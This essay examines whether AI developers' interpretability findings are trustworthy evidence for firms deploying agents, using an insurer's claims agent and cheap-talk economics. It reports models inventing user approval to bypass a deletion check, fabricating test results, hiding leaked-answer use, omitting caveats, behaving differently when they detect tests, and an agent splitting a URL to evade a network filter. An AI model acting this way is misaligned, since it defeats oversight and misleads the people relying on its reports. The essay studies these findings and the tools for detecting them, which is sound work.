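# AI developers' interpretability findings as evidence for the firms that deploy AI agents

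## What can a firm that deploys an AI agent see of the model?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a company's databases, email and payment systems, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model, and a deploying firm is a company that uses the model as an agent in its own business. Most deploying firms cannot look inside the model. Developers can, and they publish some of what they find. This field of research is called interpretability, and an interpretability finding is a statement about what a model represents or computes, based on its internal numbers instead of the text it produces. A finding can be evidence on questions that matter to a firm, such as whether an agent reports its own failures truthfully. But the developer is also the seller, so the firm has to decide how far to trust what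 the developer reports.

### An insurer and its claims agent

An insurer might want an AI agent to settle car and household claims. The agent would read the claimant's report, the policy and the repair estimate, work out what the insurer owes, order the payment and write a note for the file. Vendors already sell similar products. CLARA Analytics, for example, markets one as "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims (Claims Journal, *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches*, 2026). But Davis (2026), in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, reports that people who run claims departments would let AI do tasks but not make the decisions.

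Before an insurer lets an agent settle claims, it needs to know whether the agent would hide its own mistakes. Ordinary mistakes are a smaller obstacle. Human adjusters misread policies too, and insurers deal with that by having supervisors check a sample of files and correct the errors they find. This works only if the files accurately record what was done, because a supervisor who reads that an adjuster phoned the garage assumes that she did. If an agent pays the wrong sum but leaves a true record, the mistake costs the insurer only the error on that claim. If the agent instead writes the record so that the wrong sum looks right, sampling won't catch it, and the insurer may first hear of the problem from a claimant's lawyer.

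A firm has reason to ask what it can see of a model, because a model can conceal what it does. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case from inside the company in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model got past the check by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic reports workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. That is rare, but it could still mean almost a hundred in a million outputs, and an insurer that requires a supervisor's approval for large payments would not want even one. A milder kind of concealment was common. When Anthropic gave the model a small sample of programming tasks whose files happened to contain the solution,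 the model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

### Firm, agent and developer

The insurer knows what its policies cover and roughly what a correct settlement looks like, and it can keep all of the agent's inputs and outputs. It wants settlements that are quick, cheap and correct, with accurate records behind them. It cannot change the model, but it can rewrite the agent's instructions, take away tools, lower the sum the agent may pay without a human signature, or switch to another developer.

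The agent is an unusual kind of party. While it works on a claim, the model behind it may carry information that no person has, such as whether the agent opened the repair estimate before writing that it had. The insurer does not need to settle the disputed question of whether an agent wants anything, because training gives a model tendencies either way. If tidy file notes scored well in training, the agent may tend to write tidy notes even when the work behind them was not. The agent can also alter the claim file and move money, within the limits the insurer sets. The insurer can ask the agent whether it hides mistakes, but the answer comes from the same model whose outputs are in doubt.

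The developer knows far more than the insurer about the model's training, its behavior in tests and its internals, but far less about car insurance. Only the developer can retrain the model. This helps the insurer, because a developer that finds a habit of concealment can try to train it away, but retraining can also make a finding out of date without the insurer noticing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

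The developer also earns money each time the agent runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If the agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each claim, the developer receives $2 per claim, or $1 million a year from an insurer with half a million claims. It receives nothing while an insurer delays. The developer still has reasons to be careful, since it would lose this customer, and probably others, if a forged file note were discovered. Its interests overlap with the insurer's, but it earns revenue from the first day, and the forged note may never be discovered.

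### Weights, activations and access

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms them by multiplying and adding. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every claim. The lists of numbers that the model produces between layers are called activations, and they differ from claim to claim and from token to token. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. A fact about a claim can influence what the model writes only through the activations, so researchers look there for information that the model's text leaves out.

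Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, while someone with white-box access can read and alter its weights and activations. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale of five levels, from lowest to highest: behavioural access, documentation, partial "grey-box" access, white-box access, and verification embedded in the state. A firm that deploys an agent is at the bottom of this scale, because it has only the agent's behaviour and whatever documents the developer chooses to publish.

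A firm can learn a good deal from an agent's behaviour. An insurer that runs old claims through the agent, for example, will find out how often it misreads a policy. Concealment is harder to detect because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out in general terms, a model that suppresses a trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A thousand test claims handled without a problem are therefore good evidence only if the agent behaves the same way in service as it does in tests.

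Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are known as open-weight models. Developers of closed models have three good reasons not to share theirs. First, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying the developer. Second, the weights are the product of expensive and secret training methods, and a competitor could study them or train them further. Third, sharing the weights creates a security risk. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is restricted to vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model with no outside safeguards, and Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues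 argue for much more outside scrutiny of developers, but they accept that many such details should stay confidential. The insurer's lack of knowledge is a side effect of this justified secrecy, and a more forthcoming developer would not necessarily fix it.

### How researchers read activations

Four methods lie behind most published findings.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and answers one yes-or-no question about it. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, such as honest and deceptive replies. They then fit a list of multipliers *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high when the activation *h* comes from a deceptive reply and low when it comes from an honest one. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If one claim in a thousand contained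 a concealed error, such a probe would still raise about ten false alarms for every real case. The figures are also for the kind of deception in the test examples, which may not resemble what an agent would write in a claims file.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each of the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary learned in training. Researchers call these entries features and label each one based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In the April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model was searching a file system for the criteria for grading its task. The label is the researchers' interpretation, and someone else might have chosen a milder one.

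Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. Researchers add the feature to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is running and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic took a session in which Mythos Preview had been searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, and strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The searching fell sharply, often because the model stopped and declined to go on, although someone who had read only the label would probably have predicted an increase.

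The newest of the four produces descriptions in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models as a pair. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the pair scores higher the closer the result is to the original. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, their pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The training does not directly reward truth, and some descriptions contain inventions. When a model was working on a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, one description included a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust a broad theme that recurs over several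 tokens more than any single detail.

The method has already produced a result relevant to the insurer's test claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports on a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while programming. In 16% of cases, the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote that it was. In real conversations with users, the figure was under 1%. This does not establish that the model behaved better because it treated the situation as a test, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

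### One finding in ordinary language

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a finding close to the insurer's worry. A user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game, in a chat session where the model could not run code. The model wrote two versions of the opponent and said in its testing notes that in its runs the second version "wins decisively", though it had run neither. Anthropic applied the describing method to the activations at those words, and the descriptions included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The model's internal state appears to have marked the test result as made up at the moment the model reported it.

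An agent handling an insurance claim might note that it has compared the garage's estimate with local prices when it has not. A supervisor could discover this from the session log, but the log would not show whether the agent had lost track of what it had done or had made the comparison up. The difference affects what else in the file the supervisor can believe. Anthropic's researchers found examples of both. In some sessions, the model took a consequential step that nobody had asked for, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. That looks more like confusion than deceit, and better record-keeping might fix it.

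This evidence shows the insurer that the behaviour occurs and that white-box methods can detect it. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs, because Anthropic applied the method to sessions that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through training, and not from the version that customers use. The descriptions of a model's internal state can also be wrong, and there is no transcript to check them against. Anthropic looks for corroboration from other methods before fully trusting them.

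### A sentence the insurer cannot check

Suppose the developer seeking the insurer's business publicly reports that its researchers examined the model's internals and saw no sign that it conceals errors. To repeat the work, the insurer would need the sessions the researchers examined and the activations from those sessions, which only someone with the weights can produce. It would also need a pair of describing models trained for this particular model, which requires running reinforcement learning, an expensive form of training by trial and reward, on two copies of the model. Anthropic has released its code and some trained pairs, but the pairs are for open-weight models. The insurer could use these to learn how the method works, but could not apply them to its own agent.

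The firm would also have to retrace the researchers' judgements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, which could have sounded alarming in a system card. But those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not in earlier steps, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. A second method supported part of their account by showing that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but a reader given only that conclusion could not have known that the researchers had to choose between interpretations.

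Careful outside readers already run into this. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor model. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit sessions, internal readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. The card's wording was confusing and its results were incomplete, so cheema could not establish how common such recognition was overall. The post also notes that the card contained almost nothing on how this recognition had changed the model's behaviour.

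The insurer is in the same position, with more money at stake. A developer could publish the reassuring sentence whether its researchers spent months studying the model or never examined it. Unless the insurer happens to catch the agent concealing something, black-box access gives it no way to tell which is the case, and so no way to tell whether the sentence is hard evidence or what economists call cheap talk.

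## When is a developer's statement hard evidence rather than cheap talk?

Economists distinguish two kinds of statement that an informed seller can make to a buyer. Cheap talk takes no money or effort to produce, nobody can check it, and the seller could say it whether or not it is true. Hard evidence is a statement or document that the seller could not produce, or that someone would expose, if it were false. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) writes *M(t)* for the set of messages available to a seller who knows *t*. If *M(t)* is the same for every *t*, talk is cheap. If *M(t)* contains only *t*, the seller has to tell the truth. In intermediate cases, the seller can tell some lies but not others.

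### The insurer's decision in numbers

Suppose that 20% of the models on offer tend to conceal their own errors, which is the fault the insurer fears. Deploying a sound model earns the insurer 10 units of money, deploying a faulty one loses 60, and staying with human adjusters earns 0. If *p* is the chance of a fault, deployment earns 10(1 − *p*) − 60*p* on average, or 10 − 70*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1/7, about 14%. At 20% the average is a loss of 4, so the insurer won't deploy without more information.

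The developer has a scan of the model's activations that 95% of sound models and 30% of faulty models pass. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are sound and 760 of those pass, while 200 are faulty and 60 of those pass. So 60 of the 820 models that pass are faulty, or about 7%. That is below the 1/7 threshold, so an insurer that has verified the pass should deploy the model. Of the 180 models that fail, 140 are faulty.

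Now suppose the insurer has only the developer's word. Developers report every real pass as a pass, and they also report a share *q* of the failed scans as passes. The chance of a fault behind a reported "pass" becomes

(60 + 140*q*) / (820 + 180*q*),

which is below 1/7 only if *q* is below one half. At exactly one half, the insurer hears "pass" 910 times, and 130 of those models are faulty.

| What the insurer hears | Chance of a fault | Average gain per model offered, if the insurer deploys on "pass" |
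|---|---|---|
| A verified pass | 7% | 4 |
| "Pass", with a quarter of failed scans misreported | 11% | 2 |
| "Pass", with half of failed scans misreported | 14% | 0 |
| "Pass", with every failed scan misreported | 20% | −4 |

The insurer can therefore tolerate a good deal of lying. An MIT lecture gives a similar example in which a manager advises a chief executive on whether to go ahead with a project. Only 30% of projects are strong, and the chief executive wants at least even odds that a project is strong before approving it. The manager can say "Go" for every strong project and up to 43% of the weak ones and still be believed. The chief executive then approves 60% of all projects, half of which are weak. A developer that kept its rate of lying just under one half would benefit similarly, selling 91% of its models instead of 82%, and the insurer would lose almost all the benefit of the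 scan.

### Why a seller's word alone conveys nothing

Nothing in this arithmetic keeps *q* below one half. If the insurer deploys whenever it hears "pass", a developer with a failed scan makes the sale only if it says "pass", and both answers cost it the same to give. Every developer in that position therefore says "pass", *q* rises to 1, and an insurer that foresees this ignores the report and keeps its human adjusters. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives a sender who always wants the receiver to say yes as a case in which no other equilibrium exists. Honest developers lose too, because the insurer can't tell an honest "pass" from a false one. It deploys none of the 1,000 models, although a verified pass would have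 justified deploying 820 of them.

Talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who chooses an action after hearing from the sender. They proved that when the two prefer different actions, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof, so the theorem still holds.

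Suppose the insurer has already decided to use the agent and is choosing a limit on the share of claims the agent may settle without a human signature. The developer knows the right limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It would like a limit 0.1 higher than the right one because it earns money from use, but not much higher, because if an agent with too much freedom fails publicly, the developer loses the account. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen limit and the one it prefers. If the insurer believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to every figure, and the insurer would learn to stop believing them.

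A developer can still be credible if it reports only a range, such as "routine claims" when the share its agent can safely handle is below 0.3 and "most claims" when it is above. The insurer sets the limit at the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the agent can safely handle 0.25 of claims, the developer would like a limit of 0.35, which is 0.1 more than the insurer wants. Telling the truth gets it 0.15, which is 0.2 too low, and exaggerating gets it 0.65, which is 0.3 too high, so it tells the truth. If the developer wanted only 0.05 more than the insurer, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted 0.25 more, its statements would convey nothing. Vague language in a system card therefore doesn't prove bad faith, since a developer with a stake in the outcome and no proof may have nothing more precise to say that a buyer should believe.

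The developer has less reason for restraint when it tells the insurer whether an agent conceals errors. The insurer either deploys the agent or doesn't, and the developer wants it deployed whether or not it conceals errors, unless a concealed error would eventually cost the developer more than the sale brings in.

One exception is Wolitzky's example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An insurer choosing between two models from one developer could likewise ask the developer which is better. If the developer names the model that did better on the scan, and picks at random when they tie, the named model is faulty 9.6% of the time, which is low enough to deploy.

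I would treat that figure with caution because it depends on the two models' faults being independent, and one developer probably trains both models in similar ways. It also depends on the developer earning exactly the same from each. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria of this kind are robust, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods would follow that preference rather than the facts.

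### Reputation over repeated sales

A developer sells to the same customers year after year, which gives it a reason to be honest that a single sale would not. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile adviser may do this for a long time, because a good record makes later advice more influential. The theory also covers when such an adviser gains by using that reputation to deceive.

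A developer profits from lying about a failed scan if the revenue from the sale exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the future business it would lose if exposed. The insurer with half a million claims a year was worth $1 million a year to its developer. If exposure would cost the developer $20 million in other business, lying to earn one year's revenue is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 5%.

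Some false statements are almost certain to be exposed. If a developer exaggerates how accurately its model reads repair estimates, the insurer will know within weeks, so the developer's reputation is a good reason to believe such a claim. Rare faults are much less likely to be exposed. Suppose the agent conceals an error in one claim out of 100,000, which makes five cases a year, and supervisors re-examine 1% of files. They have a 4.9% chance of picking at least one of the five, and they would still have to recognise the error in a file written to look correct. It is also hard to punish a developer for a fault that appears late. If the first lawsuit arrives after three years, the developer will already have collected $3 million and will probably have replaced the model.

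Finding a fault in a model doesn't prove that its developer lied, because an honest developer's scan also misses some faulty models. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is unreliable. An opportunistic adviser can then mislead the public repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding out, because an honest adviser would sometimes have been wrong too.

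The insurer would be slow to learn whether a developer is honest. Of the models that an honest developer reports as passing, 7% are faulty, compared with 20% for a dishonest developer that always says "pass". If the insurer starts with even odds on which kind it faces, one faulty model raises the chance that the developer is dishonest to 73%, and seven sound models in a row then bring it back to about half. That could take years of major releases, even if every fault eventually came to light. The insurer must also be willing to leave the developer, and it may forgive a fault if the developer's next model is clearly better than its rivals'.

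### Statements that only some developers can make

Instead of trusting the speaker, a listener can ask for something that a dishonest speaker cannot supply. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models this by making the messages a speaker can send depend on the truth. In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) gives the example of a person with $10, who can say that she has $20 but cannot take out $20 and show it, as a person with $20 could.

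A buyer such as an insurer has to choose which document to ask for, and the most natural choice may be wrong. Green and Laffont's example, which Strausz sets out, has three types of agent and can be adapted to developers. The first has a faulty model, the second has a sound model it has tested lightly, and the third has a sound model it has tested thoroughly. The insurer wants to buy from the second and third. The first and second can both produce a tidy internal summary of light testing, but only the second and third can, if pressed, produce a scan that an outsider has rerun.

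A document's value as evidence depends on whether the developer with the faulty model could produce it too. If the insurer accepts either the summary or the rerun scan, that developer hands over the summary and makes the sale. The insurer therefore has to require the rerun scan from everyone, including the second developer, even though the summary would have described that developer's testing more accurately.

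Real tests, like the insurer's scan, are imperfect. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, extend Green and Laffont's approach to tests that each type passes with some probability. They realistically assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose but nobody can pass one at will, just as any pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well. A buyer can therefore reward a pass but should be careful about rewarding a failure.

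The interpretability result that helps a sale is often that researchers looked for a fault and did not find it. Any developer can get that result by looking carelessly, with a badly trained probe or a sample of easy cases. A clean scan is hard evidence only if a faulty model would have produced a different result. A developer could support this by planting a known fault in a copy of the model and showing that the same scan detects it. The test would be better still if the people running the scan did not know which copy had the fault.

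The developer might instead pay an outside laboratory to run the scan. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2018), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse a sender who commissions a study and may turn out to be able to change the report. They define credibility as the probability that the sender cannot change it. In the insurer's case, a developer that can change a failed result will do so, so *q* is the probability that the developer can change the report. With the scan in this example, the laboratory's credibility therefore has to be above one half for its "pass" to be worth acting on. Even if the scan never made a mistake, credibility would have to be above one third.

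### Evidence that the buyer can follow

Even if the developer hands over a complete analysis, the insurer's staff may be unable to tell whether it is right. In *Modes of Communication*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2004) argue that how hard information is depends partly on who receives it. Their example is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute, or with little mathematics, learns almost nothing from the proof and has to judge instead whether the author is able to prove such a theorem and whether she might circulate a sloppy argument. For that reader the proof is soft information. It becomes harder as the reader has more time and training, and as the author puts more effort into writing clearly. In their model, the probability that the receiver understands the content is *xy*, where *x* is the sender's effort and *y* the receiver's, so if either makes no effort, the receiver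 has only the sender's word to go on.

Most insurers are in nearly the same position as a reader who has one minute to evaluate a developer's finding. They could hire an interpretability researcher, but other firms deploy the same model, and each has a reason to wait for another to do the work. Dewatripont and Tirole cite psychology experiments in which people who share responsibility for evaluating a message think about it less. People who expect to explain a message to others process it more carefully, so an insurer might learn more by making one named manager defend the finding to the board.

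Dewatripont and Tirole also show that a buyer can be worse off when the seller's product becomes more likely to suit it, because the buyer accepts a proposal without any explanation once the chance that it is good passes a threshold. If the insurer gains 10 from a good model and loses 60 from a faulty one, the threshold is 6/7, so it deploys on trust when the chance of a fault is below 1/7. When 20% of models are faulty, the developer has to produce a verified pass to sell anything, and the insurer gains 4 on average. If better training reduces the share of faulty models to 10%, the insurer deploys on trust and gains only 3. The developer then has no reason to show it the scan, which could only lose it the sale. If the insurer had kept insisting on the scan, it would have gained 6.75.

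The result applies to a buyer that only has to approve or refuse. The insurer is in this position because it does not need to understand the scan to use the agent. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when the seller knows whether its product is good, there is sometimes a second possible outcome, in which the buyer treats a recommendation it cannot understand as a bad sign, so a seller with a good product makes the effort to explain.

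Buyers who cannot follow the content rely on facts about the speaker, such as endorsements and past record, which Dewatripont and Tirole call cues. A moderately good cue makes people study the content more closely, because it is more likely to be worth their time, but a very good cue makes them stop reading. A developer with an excellent reputation for safety research may therefore face less scrutiny of any particular finding than one that customers only partly trust. More pages don't necessarily help buyers either. Dewatripont and Tirole describe managers who overwhelm a board of directors with minor information to keep it from finding the important part quickly. A long system card could have the same effect on an insurer, even if nobody intended it.

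### The five conditions

The problem of checking developers' claims is not new. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by a large group of organisations, proposed mechanisms to make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy easier to verify. For an interpretability finding, the theory above leads to five conditions. A finding counts as hard evidence if it meets all of them:

1. The finding is specific enough to be wrong.
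2. Someone else can repeat the analysis.
3. A faulty model would be less likely to yield the finding.
4. The reader knows which analyses the developer ran and which it left out.
5. The model that the researchers examined is the served model, the exact model that answers the deploying firm's requests.

A finding that fails one condition may still be true and useful, but the insurer then has to take the developer's word on that point and ask again what keeps the developer honest.

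The statement "We saw no concerning signs of concealment" fails the first condition, because nobody has said which signs would be concerning. A developer could instead report that a particular probe, at a stated threshold, flagged 12 of 10,000 claims-handling sessions. If another researcher repeated the test with the same model, probe and sessions and counted 300, the developer would have to explain the difference.

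That researcher needs access to the weights or activations, so the second condition is difficult to meet for a closed model. An outside auditor could repeat the work on the insurer's behalf. Repeating a sample of the analyses is enough if the developer cannot predict which ones the auditor will choose and would lose more from exposure than it would gain from a false report. The auditor must be competent enough to notice an error, just as a reader must know enough mathematics to check the thirty-page proof.

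In the insurer's case, the third condition means that a verified pass justifies deployment only if a faulty model passes less than two-thirds as often as a sound one. If 95% of sound models pass, the scan can let through up to 63% of faulty models and still be worth acting on. The insurer's scan lets through 30%, which leaves some room for error. But if nobody has tested the scan on models known to be faulty, the insurer has no basis for the 30% figure, and the true rate could as easily be 80%.

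Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* asks that outsiders be able to trust developers' statements about risk as "complete and accurate". Accuracy alone does not meet the fourth condition. If a developer runs four independent scans of this quality and mentions only one that the model passed, its report is accurate, but the chance of a fault is 16% and the insurer should not deploy.

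The fifth condition can fail through deceit or ordinary maintenance. Brundage warns that a laboratory could deceptively choose which model to show its auditors, and cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal to show that even a car is hard to verify. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only when the software detected a laboratory test, so the official measurements did not reflect their emissions on the road. A developer can honestly create a similar mismatch by scanning a model in January and retraining it in March. Anthropic's finding about the invented test results in the browser game, for instance, came from an early snapshot. If a scan of one version reveals nothing about the next, a verified pass justifies deployment only when the insurer is more than 45% sure that it is using the version that passed.

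## What interpretability findings do developers publish, and how many can be checked?

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a section on white-box investigations. It covered how the model's internal representations changed during training, and what happened when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic has continued to publish such findings in 2026. Its system cards are the closest an insurer can get to examining a Claude model's internals, but each finding depends on the method, the model version and the sessions chosen, none of which the insurer controls.

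### Findings from Anthropic's 2026 cards

The newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It is the source of the 43% figure for audit sessions in which internal readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice. To repeat that count, a reader would need the sessions, the readouts and the rule for deciding when a readout and a choice are linked. In a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment (a tendency to act against what a model's developer or users intend) is low. But Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's risk ratings as ultimately a matter of "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement.

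Customers who read only the launch announcement see less of the evidence. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic bases its claim that the model behaves well on an automated behavioural audit, a black-box test that scores the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, calls the announcement clear and specific, but objects that nobody outside the company can check the announcement's comparisons with earlier models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release but did not try to assess its alignment.

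In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its white-box procedure step by step. A Claude model read the transcripts that monitoring had flagged, using the method for describing activations to look for places where the activations differed from the written text or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and humans reviewed the groups. Each behaviour was also rated on a five-point scale for how much the internal readout revealed about the model's motives.

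The work produced ten patterns. Two of them, invented test results and invented user approval, came up earlier because they resemble the insurer's problem. In a third, which is at least as close to that problem, the model represents a caveat as important but leaves it out of its answer. For example, a claims agent might write that a policy covers a burst pipe and omit an exclusion it had registered as relevant. In a fourth, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggests that it had settled on the action before the reasoning began. That reasoning would mislead a supervisor about how the model reached its decision.

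Not all of the ten patterns are bad. In one simulation, the model talked for many simulated months to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It refused to make major life decisions for the user and pointed the user back towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "reward-model scoring example". The good conduct was real, but that phrase makes it weaker evidence of how the model would treat an actual user.

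Anthropic does not give the number of transcripts in this analysis or the frequency of any pattern. It does give sample sizes elsewhere in the same card, such as the roughly 4,100 investigations per model in the behavioural audit. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than its predecessors. But the audit's published results are average scores, which an insurer can't easily turn into a rate. An average one-tenth of a point above the bottom of a ten-point scale could mean that a tenth of the sessions were slightly bad, or that about one in a hundred was as bad as possible.

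Repeating the white-box analysis would require the investigator's instructions and the definitions of the five ratings, as well as the transcripts, activations and describing models that any such check requires. Even then, a repeat might find different patterns, because a Claude model did both the searching and the sorting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that another Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, so it is unlikely to have distorted the results much, but it is a reason to want a different investigator.

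In the card for Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article from IT之家, describes a case from Anthropic's August Risk Report. A Mythos 5 agent was told to extract data from a public web page without using the internet. After the system blocked its first request, the agent split the web address into pieces to get it past the filter and made a second request, which it described in its reasoning log as a harmless test of the connection. Anthropic decoded the activations and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

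A careful reader could have found the split address in that log without white-box access, but the activations helped settle whether the agent's account was sincere, as they did with the invented test results.

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic relied more on sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of labelled features described earlier. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, says that Anthropic trained the autoencoder on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from the later stage of training. To find which features mattered for an action, researchers calculated how much a small change in each would alter the model's output. The labels included "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, reports that features for concealment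 and rule violation were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of either. To check this, an outsider would need the weights, the sessions and the same autoencoder, because a newly trained one would probably divide the activations into somewhat different features.

The same assessment shows that a short search can rule out little. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to run about a dozen kinds of test. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only later.

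Anthropic has also tried to measure how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Researchers use steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then compare its behaviour with and without the suppression. In Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour rose modestly, according to the model's card, released in February and quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects".

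A modest effect on the rate of concealed errors can still mean many more errors for a particular customer. If suppressing the representation raised the rate by one in 10,000, an insurer with half a million claims a year would face 50 more concealed errors annually, and an increase of one percentage point would mean 5,000 more. Suppression may also be incomplete, and the experiment would then understate how much the model's behaviour depends on recognising the test.

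### Claim 3.4 and hidden misalignment

Developers also use findings like these to support much broader conclusions. Claim 3 of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. This means misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered, that could do serious harm, and that appears in many kinds of situations. Anthropic gives four supporting claims. It judges such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models (Claim 3.1), somewhat unlikely based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial (3.2), somewhat unlikely given how it trained these particular models (3.3), and unlikely "given our alignment assessment" (3.4). Only Claim 3.4 rests mainly on examining the finished models.

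The alignment assessment is mostly behavioural. In its review of the earlier report, on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. The proportions are similar in the Fable 5.1 card, where white-box analysis fills four of the alignment assessment's 49 pages. Those four pages are in a part about whether the other results are reliable.

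However, page counts are a poor guide to how much an argument depends on each of its parts. Suppose that before any testing, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 5%, and that a sound model always passes the assessment. A misaligned model clever enough to recognise tests might pass the behavioural part 80% of the time, so a clean result would lower the chance only to about 4%. If white-box analysis would catch half of the misaligned models that passed the behavioural part, a clean result on both would lower the chance to about 2%. The analysis described in four pages would then have lowered the chance more than the evidence in the other 45. But if white-box analysis would catch only a tenth of those models, the chance would stay near 3.7%, and the argument would depend almost entirely on Claims 3.1 to 3.3.

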